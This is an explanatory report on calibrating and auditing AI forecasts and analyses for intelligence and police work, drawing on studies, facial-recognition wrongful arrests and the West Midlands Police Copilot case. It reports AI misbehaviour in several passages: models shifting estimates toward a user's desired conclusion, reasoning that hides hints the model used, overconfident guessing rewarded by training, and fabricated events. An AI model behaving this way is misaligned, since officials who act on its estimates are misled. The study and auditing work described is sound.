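The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it to state one. Sarfati and colleagues found that their small forecasting model was nearly calibrated when it stated a confidence below 50%, but overconfident above that. Answers it rated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it rated at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

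Letting the model reason for longer did little to help. A larger version of the model was almost equally confident whether it answered immediately or reasoned first, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When its immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and settled more firmly on the same wrong answer in 72%.

A developer with access to the model can also make it answer yes or no and read off the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Dai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B and got a Brier score of 0.265, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The model's stated probabilities scored better, at 0.157. The model wrote out its reasons before answering, and those reasons had often pushed the probability of "yes" close to 0 or 1.

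Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. The average is usually better than a single answer, as the table shows. Treating agreement among the answers as the probability of being right is riskier, because agreement depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random each answer is. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% over most of that range.

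They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer will prove correct, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. The probe's expected calibration error was 4.4 points, against 9.3 for the model's stated confidence, and discrimination was about equal at 76%. On two other models, which they had not trained for forecasting, the probe cut the calibration error from 28.7 points to 5.4 and from 25.5 to 10.2.

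These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because it had learned from thousands of past outcomes while the stated confidence had not been corrected. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a model already trained to state it well. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower error than the probe (12.5 points against 14.3), though the probe still discriminated better between right and wrong answers. An agency should try ordinary recalibration first, especially as a probe requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of the leading models rarely give.

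### Rewarding correct answers alone

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic check rewards the model's good answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it loses no points for claiming to be 99% sure. Sarfati and colleagues note that such training can worsen calibration even as it improves accuracy.

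One remedy they describe subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

Suppose each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus the squared difference between that score and the model's stated probability. A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.40 if it claims certainty. A model that states its true probability p of being right averages p², so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. To make it decline weak guesses as well, a developer can score wrong answers below "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises the model's average score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

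Dai and colleagues tested two models that other developers had trained for forecasting with scoring-rule rewards. An 8-billion-parameter model rewarded for accuracy and a low Brier score had an expected calibration error of 8.4 points, compared with 16.4 for the model it was built from. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the logarithmic score had an error of 4.6 points, compared with 11.1 for its base model. On Kalshi, however, the larger model's error was 15.9 points, compared with 9.7 for its base model, so calibration training, like recalibration, can fail on unfamiliar questions.

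### When an average should move outwards

Averaging several forecasts reduces error by an amount that depends on how much they disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60%, another gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier costs are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, costs only 0.0625. The saving of 0.0225 is the square of 15 percentage points, the distance of each forecast from the average. This always holds:

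error of the average = average error − average squared distance from the average

The average forecast therefore cannot score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it may well score worse than the best of them. If all the forecasts agree, averaging does not improve the score.

Sometimes the average is too cautious. Suppose three detectives each begin with even odds that a suspect is guilty. Each finds a different, unrelated clue with a likelihood ratio of 4, and so estimates an 80% chance of guilt. Their average is 80%, but the three clues together multiply the odds by 64, which gives 98%. If all three had read the same witness statement, 80% would be correct. Moving the average further from 50% therefore helps when people hold different evidence, but makes the result overconfident when they share the same evidence.

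The push should be away from the base rate, not away from 50%. Suppose the base rate is 5% and three analysts with unrelated clues each say 20%. Each clue has raised the probability from 5% to 20%, and together the three clues justify about 85%. Pushing 20% away from 50% would lower the estimate when it should rise.

In practice nobody knows how much evidence overlaps, so evaluators use past cases to estimate how far to move the combined forecast away from 50%, applying the recalibration formula to the averaged log-odds. When forecasts are confident, averaging log-odds already gives a slightly more extreme result than averaging probabilities. For example, four forecasts of 95% and one of 50% average to 86% as probabilities, but to 91% through log-odds. Across 400 questions, Murphy found that averaging five runs of his system beat a single run, and that using log-odds added at most a small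 gain. In preliminary tests, giving the reasoning from all the runs to another language model for a final answer did worse than simple averaging.

### Five copies are not five witnesses

Averaging cannot fix an error that most of the judgements share, as an example from Murphy shows. After President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the "Gulf of America", five runs of the same system searched separately and estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would show the new name before July 2025. Only one run gave weight to the site's use of fixed map images, which someone has to redraw by hand. Its estimate was 28%, while the other four averaged about 64%. The average of all five was 57%, and the new name did not appear in time.

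If an official had treated the five runs as independent evidence and multiplied their odds, she would have reached a probability of 80%. But the four mistaken runs came from the same model and had the same blind spot, so the second, third and fourth added little information to the first.

The formula for questions with correlated outcomes also applies to these runs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, five runs are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts, and fifty runs would be equivalent to only slightly more.

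Combining forecasts from different models should help more than repeating one model. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 questions and scored every permitted way to build a team of five forecasts. Their scale gives 0 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok ranked only third on its own, but the best team without it scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

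This evidence is only suggestive. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, and they give no margins of error. They also allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so they never tested five copies of the best model.

The same problem can arise between agencies. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using the same CIA-built AI tool, Osiris. Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an unnamed author's warning about "synthetic consensus", in which agencies rely on the same models and overlapping data, and leaders mistake the common output for independent agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that an analyst who believes the AI is all-knowing may hesitate to challenge it.

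Such agreement is weak evidence. If a second agency gives the same documents to the same model, it will probably get the same answer whether that answer is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of its agreement is close to 1. Buying from different vendors may help less than expected, given how similar GPT-5's and Gemini's forecasts were. The same forged report can also mislead different models.

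To find out whether two systems share their errors, an evaluator should check how often both are wrong on the same question, using questions whose answers are now known. Agreement alone doesn't prove shared errors, since two excellent forecasters would also agree. If each system is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 8%, an official should count them as little more than one source.

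### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, which means leaving a question to a person when the chance of error is too high. Suppose a system names the owner of each of 1,000 seized phones. It gives 400 of its answers a probability of 95%, 300 a probability of 80%, and 300 a probability of 60%.

| Minimum probability for an answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers if calibrated | Wrong answers if overconfident (b = 0.6) |
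|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 281 (28%) |
| 80% | 700 | 80 (11%) | 149 (21%) |
| 95% | 400 | 20 (5%) | 58 (15%) |

A stricter minimum means fewer errors but more work for the staff, who have to identify the other 600 owners themselves. Those will tend to be the harder cases. The last column assumes that the system needs an adjustment of b = 0.6 and nobody has made it. The agency then expects one answer in 20 to be wrong, but about one in seven is.

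Abstention works only if the measure of uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, it removes correct and incorrect answers in equal proportion. Dai and colleagues compared three such measures for forecasting. When models were asked to state their confidence in their forecasts, lower confidence did not generally go with larger errors. The spread among repeated answers was more informative, though less so for the most uncertain questions. The width of the Beta-Bernoulli curve tracked errors most consistently.

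That width works like a rating of analytic confidence. A system can report a 50% forecast for a fair coin, but a 50% forecast made without any relevant evidence should go to an analyst who can search further.

Vendors can make a system look accurate by having it refuse difficult questions, so an evaluator should ask for both the error rate and the share of questions answered. The error rates of two systems are comparable only when both answer the same share of questions.

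A minimum confidence that worked last year may fail when the questions or documents change. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from the training material, the discrimination of Sarfati and colleagues' model fell from 76% to 59%, too low for its stated confidence to be much help in choosing which answers to withhold. The probe's calibration error also rose from 4.4 points to 14.0. Accuracy also depends on the evidence supplied. The model was right at least 86% of the time when the news articles it was given contained the correct answer, and no more than 33% of the time when they didn't. A system tested on well-documented cases may therefore make many more errors on cases with little documentation.

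An agency can watch for this by counting errors among the model's most confident answers. In intelligence work, though, outcomes may take months to arrive, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The agency would then have to reset its corrections and its minimum using outcomes from the new version.

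## How thin evidence turns into a confident story

Recalibration adjusts every 95% the same way, whether it is well-founded or baseless, so someone also has to examine the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Analysts and detectives made most of the mistakes found there long before they had software to help.

### Why a coherent account feels probable

Suppose an analyst writes that a dealer sold the militia some rockets, a truck took them to a port, a freighter carried them up the coast, fishing boats met the freighter at night, and the boats brought the rockets upriver. She thinks the sale is 80% likely, and each later step is 80% likely if the earlier ones happened. The probability that the whole account is true is

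0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%.

A reviewer could fairly call each step "likely", but the account as a whole is "unlikely" on both the American and British scales. Many readers would still find it more convincing than the bare claim that a dealer sold the rockets, even though each added step is another way for it to be wrong.

The 33% is the probability that this account is true, but the militia could have obtained rockets some other way. If there is a 30% chance that it has rockets when the account is wrong, the overall probability that it has them is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or 53%. If a reviewer finds that one step is false, the account is wrong, but the militia may still have rockets.

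The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in 1982, as they report in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave people a reason for suspending relations, which probably made the suspension easier to imagine.

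The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former student activist, and 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics reply that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". That may explain some of the answers about Linda, but not the Istanbul result, because each group there saw only one scenario.

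Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found a similar effect in mock jurors. For *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), they had students listen to the same evidence from a murder trial, but arranged each side's evidence either in the order of events or witness by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of students voted to convict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. The students didn't deliberate with other jurors, so the effect may be smaller in real trials.

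Software that turns a case file into a timeline puts the evidence in story order. If the timeline covers the main suspect's movements and leaves his alibi in an attachment, the officer who reads it is in much the same position as the students who heard the prosecution's story.

### When detail is evidence

Detectives often trust a witness more when he gives details, and this can be justified if someone checks the details independently. Suppose an informant claims he watched the crew load the freighter, and an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance he was there. He says the crew lashed a blue container to the stern, and a satellite photograph from that morning shows one. If a real eyewitness would get this right 90% of the time and someone inventing the story would get it right 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 18, and the probability that he was there rises from 50% to 95%.

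Confirming a detail is strong evidence only if the detail was hard to guess. If he had said only that the freighter left after dark, and 60% of people inventing a story would have said the same, the ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise only to 60%. Confirmation also supports only the claims that the detail bears on. Anyone on the quay could have seen a blue container, so the photograph is good evidence that the informant was at the port but very little evidence about what was inside the container.

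The analyst also has to report the details that didn't check out. An informant who gets one detail right out of twelve has shown much less reliability than one who gives a single detail and gets it right.

### One warning sign, counted twice

Suppose one vessel in 1,000 off a certain coast carries contraband. A warning sign, such as a gap in the position signal, appears on 80% of vessels carrying contraband and 2% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 40, so the odds that a vessel showing the sign carries contraband are 40 to 999, a probability of about 4%.

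People are bad at this calculation even when they have all the numbers. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1982), Tversky and Kahneman describe a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies cab colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Out of 100 cabs, he would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones. The probability that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. The most common answer people gave was 80%, the witness's reliability.

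People did better when the problem said that green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. They seem to use a base rate more readily when it helps explain what happened, which is a reason to be wary of leaving a base rate in a footnote.

Now a second agency reports the same gap in the ship's signal. If this were an independent sign of equal quality, the likelihood ratio of 40 would apply twice, raising the odds from 1:999 to 1,600:999, a probability of about 62%. If the second agency copied the first one's report, the probability is still 4%. A third report, also copied but counted as independent, would raise the mistaken figure to 98%.

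Often nobody knows whether the second report is a copy. Even a small chance that it is makes a large difference.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability of contraband |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 4% |

The fall is so steep because only 2% of clean ships with one sign would show a second, independent one. A clean ship is much more likely to get two reports through copying than through two independent signs.

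Yu and Wessler report a similar case, that of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother. They write for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that has taken up her case. After a series of bank frauds in Maryland, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. To them, a single search by an unknown person looked like two pieces of evidence, a recognition and a separate police investigation. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

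### Missing evidence, selective search and deception

Suppose officers look for a second, independent sign on the ship and find nothing. The sign would be absent from 20% of smugglers' ships and 98% of clean ones, so its absence lowers the probability of contraband from 4% to about 0.8%. If nobody looked, the probability stays at 4%. A report that lists only what officers found would be the same in both cases, so the file should also record the searches that found nothing.

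Selective search causes the opposite error. If officers check a clean ship for ten unrelated signs of this quality, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one. A commander who hears only that "a warning sign" turned up will put the probability of contraband at 4%, but it should be about 0.5% after accounting for all ten checks. If he also learned that the other nine signs were absent, he could practically rule out contraband, because a smuggler's ship would show about eight of the ten.

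Software makes it easy to search this way. If one innocent message in 1,000 sounds suspicious, a phone with 40,000 innocent messages contains about 40 suspicious ones. A detective who asks an assistant for everything that links the phone's owner to the warehouse may get two pages of them. To judge how strong this evidence is, he would need to know how many such messages an innocent person's phone contains, and what the rest of this phone shows about where the owner was.

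Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, can have the same effect without any dishonesty. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes how Florida police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. They obtained a warrant based on a facial recognition match and a restaurant employee's selection of his photograph from a lineup. According to Dillon's lawsuit, they didn't tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", although Dillon lived five hours away, or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. These are one side's claims, but prosecutors have dropped the charges.

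Police forces may draw different conclusions from the same face match. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota after police in Fargo relied on a match. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which draws on her lawsuit. Lipps alleges in the suit that no record or witness placed her in North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

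An adversary can change these rates. If smugglers learn that patrols look for gaps in position signals, most will leave their transmitters on. If the share of smugglers' ships with the sign fell from 80% to 20%, a ship that showed it would have only a 1% chance of carrying contraband, and the absence of the sign would be weaker evidence that a ship was clean. A rival could also waste the patrols' time by faking the sign on clean ships. There are so many clean ships that faking it on just 2% of them would halve the original 4% chance that a ship with the sign carries contraband. Neither change would show up in the records until someone had opened enough containers.

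Forged documents are even harder to judge, because a good forger writes what the analyst expects. Suppose 95% of forged reports would fit her theory perfectly, compared with 60% of genuine ones, since real events are untidy. A perfect fit would then be weak evidence of forgery, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, but the analyst would probably take it as a sign that the report is genuine.

### Ten false matches in a million faces

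When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they can compare it with a database of photographs. A search of one million records with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 will produce about ten false matches. If the culprit is in the database and the system finds him, there are about 11 candidates, and one chosen at random has a 9% chance of being the culprit. If there is only a 50% chance that he is in the database, the figure falls to about 5%. A database of 40 million photographs would produce about 400 false matches at the same rate.

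Face recognition software usually ranks the possible matches, and the first is more likely to be right than the tenth. How much more likely depends on the quality of the picture, and pictures from crime scenes are often poor. Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old.

A low false-match rate can be accurate and still mislead. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a live trial and received 209 alerts, of which eight were incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. An officer approaching someone in the street needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.8%.

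A detective can infer little about database searches even from the 3.8% figure. The Australian cameras compared passers-by with a list of people the police already wanted, and some of those people evidently did walk past. A detective trying to identify a thief from a picture may be searching a database that doesn't include the thief.

Detectives often show a witness the matched person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of people unconnected to the case. A lineup can be useful when the suspect came to their attention for some reason other than his face. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. Her choice of the suspect has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise a 9% probability of guilt to about 38%.

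But facial recognition picks out people who look like the culprit. An innocent man it selects from a million people will resemble the culprit more than the others in the lineup do, so the witness might pick him 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, and the probability rises only from 9% to 11%. (The rates are invented, but the ratio will be low whenever the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit.) Even an honest witness with an excellent memory adds little, because she is confirming that the two faces are alike, which the software had already established.

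Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind. An officer who compares the two photographs adds no more than the witness does. To tell the culprit from his look-alikes, detectives need evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as phone records, fingerprints or stolen goods. Eurasia Review suggests imagining the file without the name the software supplied, and asking what reliable evidence would still connect this person to the crime.

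### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams's case shows how the two errors combine. In 2018 a thief stole from a Shinola watch store in Detroit, and facial recognition software flagged Williams's driving-licence photograph as a likely match for a man on the security video, as Gander Newsroom (2024) reports. Police arrested him in January 2020. According to his lawsuit, the woman who picked him from a photo lineup worked for the store's security contractor and had seen only the video, not the theft itself. She was therefore comparing the same footage with the same man's face again, so her choice added almost no new evidence against him.

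The lawsuit also alleged that a detective misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it had followed its general policies at the time and later introduced a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. Extra sign-offs help only if the reviewers have evidence beyond the two faces to examine. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

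The city settled with Williams in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the new rules. Police may not arrest someone on a facial recognition result alone, or on that result plus a lineup that directly followed it. They may not hold such a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

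Detroit also agreed to review its facial recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and to notify a prosecutor of any arrest that officers made without independent evidence, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

The lineup rule directly addresses the double counting, but there is little evidence yet about how well it works. Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list of 14 wrongful arrests includes three in Detroit, all between 2019 and 2023, before the settlement. Even if wrongful arrests had continued at the earlier rate of three in five years, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none between the settlement and the list. Cases also take time to surface. Kimberlee Williams's arrest was nearly five years old when the ACLU publicised it.

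Similar arrests have continued elsewhere, though counts of known US cases vary by source. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, Attack of the Fanboy reported in September 2026. The ACLU had counted 15 in June, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March.

We can't calculate an error rate from these counts, because nobody has published how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. The counts are also minimums, because someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never find out that software supplied his name. The ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn’t Commit* points out that Robert Williams's case was unique because the public knew about it.

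Some British officers make the same mistake with database searches. The police inspectorate found that some investigators did not understand that a match is intelligence, not evidence, according to *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, a UA.News article based on a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that forces were not recording how they used the technology, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Without such records, nobody can calculate how often a match leads to the wrong person.

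### What language models add

Language models write fluently whether the evidence is strong or weak. If five reports each say that something "probably" happened, a model can join them with "then" and "because" and leave out the hedges. The officer who receives the summary sees a smooth account, with no sign that it depends on five uncertain steps with a joint probability of 33%. A model can also write fluently about events that never happened, as Copilot did in the account that misled West Midlands Police.

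Models also tend to agree with their users, a pattern known as sycophancy. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes earlier studies which found that models endorsed users' political views and factual misconceptions more often than accuracy would justify. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations. If a detective types "I think the brother did it" before asking for an assessment, the model may simply restate his theory in more polished language.

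Allen and Peterson tested whether a model's analysis would shift even when the user stated only a goal. They used artificial price data, so they knew the right answer. The data covered 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. Mergers gradually raised prices by 7–10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, so the average rise was 4.17% by the end. A sound but simpler analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%.

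Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received the data with one of three instructions. The neutral one asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to show either that they do or that they don't. The Google models did each task 15 times and the others 30 times. All the models also repeated the tasks with the data relabelled as coming from shops, which brought the total to 2,160 answers.

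The models that were most accurate with the neutral instruction often shifted most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The shop data gave the same overall pattern.

The measure of stability may exaggerate the trade-off between accuracy and stability. It is

(neutral estimate − estimate under negative pressure) / neutral estimate

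A model whose estimate falls from 2% to 0.5% scores 0.75, where zero means no movement. But a model that finds no effect under either instruction also scores zero, so it looks stable even though it has missed the answer. Allen and Peterson also marked each answer out of nine for method and accuracy, and the best models again lost the most under pressure. These marks have a similar weakness, since a model that starts with a high mark has more to lose. The finding that several leading models shifted towards the user's goal is better supported than the finding that better models shift more.

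One could also object that a user who writes "I want to show" is asking for one side's case, and that a model which supplies it has followed the instruction. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the findings sympathetically without changing its estimate. Their reply seems right for intelligence and police work, because the commander who reads the estimate probably never saw the instruction. But analysing a table of prices is quite different from weighing witness statements, so the size of the effect in a criminal case is unknown.

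An agency can run this test on its own system with a constructed case, such as the theft from the police store. In three separate runs, staff ask how likely it is that a particular clerk took the cash. In the first they ask only that question, in the second they add that the detective wants to show that he did, and in the third that the detective wants to show that he didn't. If the answers are 35%, 60% and 15%, the estimate depends heavily on the detective's stated aim. In live cases, staff should ask what the evidence supports, without naming a preferred conclusion.

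The model's written reasons will not reliably reveal the influence, as Sarfati and colleagues found when they removed news articles. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues inserted hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. Newer models may mention such hints more often.

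### Do models make the classic errors?

Language models sometimes avoid errors that people usually make. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, gave that early model several standard puzzles. It avoided the usual base-rate error in the cab problem but committed the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, and small changes to the puzzles could cause serious mistakes. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models on similar tasks. The models' mistakes often differed from typical human ones, and the same model could answer a question differently each time it was run.

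Developers have replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The puzzles are also poor tests, because their answers appear in many textbooks and they include every number the solver needs. In a real file, the base rate is usually missing or hard to find among hundreds of pages.

A more useful test hides the same problems in ordinary casework. An evaluator could describe the ship with the warning sign and leave the base rate in an annex, then check whether the system's answer is closer to 4% or 80%. To test for double counting, she could add a reworded copy of the first report, leaving their shared origin visible to anyone who checks, and see whether the system's probability changes.

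To test for the conjunction fallacy, she could ask the system for the probability of the freighter's voyage in one session, and for the probability of the voyage followed by the night-time transfer in another. The system has committed the fallacy if it gives the longer story the higher probability.

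## Tracing a report back to its sources

Test cases can show what mistakes a system tends to make, but an officer who has to act on a particular report needs to know whether that report is sound. To check, she needs its provenance, the recorded path of each claim from its original source to the finished text. A provenance audit traces each claim back along that path.

### The audit, step by step

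1. Split the report into claims small enough to be true or false separately.
2. Find the original source of each claim, which means the person or instrument that recorded it, not a later report that repeats it.
3. Open the source and check that it contains the claim, with the same names, numbers, dates and hedges.
4. Mark anything the source doesn't contain as inference, and note who or what drew it.
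5. Look for claims that share an origin.
6. Search for evidence that the author did not seek.

A language model might draft this sentence from the files on the militia by the river: "Three agencies confirm that the militia has moved bridging equipment to the river for an attack." The sentence contains at least four claims, though it reads as one fact.

| Claim | What the staff find | Result |
|---|---|---|
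| There is bridging equipment near the river | An image analyst labelled shapes in a photograph of 18 February "possible pontoons" | Has a source, but the draft dropped "possible" |
| The militia moved it there | No document mentions a move | No source |
| It is for an attack | No document gives a purpose | The model's inference |
| Three agencies confirm this | Two of the three cite the first one's photograph | One source |

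The staff can accurately write that one photograph shows possible pontoons near the river, and that they infer a crossing may be planned. For the sixth step, they could pull last summer's photographs of the same bank. If the shapes were already there, nothing has moved. The model did not check those earlier photographs because nobody asked it to.

Sometimes an auditor can trace a claim only as far as a lost note or an unrecorded conversation. The auditor should then mark the claim "source unknown" rather than assume that a respectable author must have had a source.

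Few offices have time to trace every claim in a long document. They can trace every claim whose removal would change the decision, and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives a rough error rate but doesn't show that the unchecked claims are supported. If 5% of a report's claims have no support, a sample of 20 will include none of them about 36% of the time.

### How West Midlands Police came to cite a match that never happened

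On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away fans. Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council body that advises on conditions for large events, had recommended giving the Israeli club no tickets, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police had relied heavily on what happened in Amsterdam a year earlier, when Maccabi's visit to Ajax led to serious disorder.

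Two official accounts trace that advice. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) is a letter to the Home Secretary from the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) is a report by MPs who questioned the police twice and saw some evidence in confidence. Together they give this order of events:

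- **1 October 2025.** A West Midlands officer holds a video call with Dutch police commanders. Nobody records it. He takes notes by hand, turns them into an email and disposes of the notes.
- **7 October.** The police brief the advisory group orally. Apart from one officer's mistake about burning flags, Cooke finds nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing.
- **9 October.** The group's chair asks for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans.
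- **10 October.** The gold commander, the officer in charge of overall strategy, replies with a letter that contains false statements about Amsterdam.
- **16 October.** The police give a second oral briefing, which leaves those statements out. The group advises a ban.
- **24 October.** After public criticism, including from the prime minister, the group meets to consider the matter afresh. It has a new written report from the silver commander, who runs the tactical plan. The report repeats errors from the letter and adds others, among them a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

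West Ham played no such match. The reference, which an officer described to inspectors as "an AI hallucination", came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web. It first appeared in the written report, eight days after the group advised a ban, so it can't have persuaded the group to give that advice.

AI may still have contributed to the original advice. The Home Affairs Committee reports that some of the questionable claims in the 10 October letter also came from an AI search, but it doesn't say which, and its evidence for this is confidential. Cooke, writing a month before the MPs, links only the West Ham match to Copilot. The two accounts are compatible, because Cooke called his views preliminary and the MPs saw further evidence. Even so, nobody outside the inquiries can tell how much of the Amsterdam story came from a chatbot.

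### Eight inaccuracies in one report

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and makes clear that there were others.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Copilot |
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | The Dutch say 1,200; the force's own record of their briefing says about 2,000 | A "professional assumption", according to the chief constable |
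| More than 200 travelling fans had links to Israel's armed forces | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Not published |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, not neighbourhoods | Not published |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police describe one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Not published |
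| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver | Not published |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Not published |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | Not published |

According to the Home Affairs Committee, the report's false claims about the fans' behaviour were "partly AI-generated", so Copilot may account for some of the entries marked "not published" in the last column. But people can make all of these mistakes without software.

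The officer numbers are a good example. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that during the call they had given 5,000 as the number of officers deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. The most likely explanation is that someone attached the Paris figure to Amsterdam, but this is an inference, and it doesn't fit easily with the chief constable's explanation that 5,000 was an assumption. The handwritten notes might have settled the question. Even without them, comparing the force's report with its own records would have revealed the contradiction.

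The canal story changed in stages. The official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, describe one Maccabi fan in a canal. By 10 October this had become "people were thrown into the river", and by 24 October the claim was that Maccabi fans had thrown in "innocent members of the public", which turned the victim's side into the attackers. The third step of the audit is meant to catch such errors, because a reader who only checks that the source mentions someone being thrown into the water will pass the claim.

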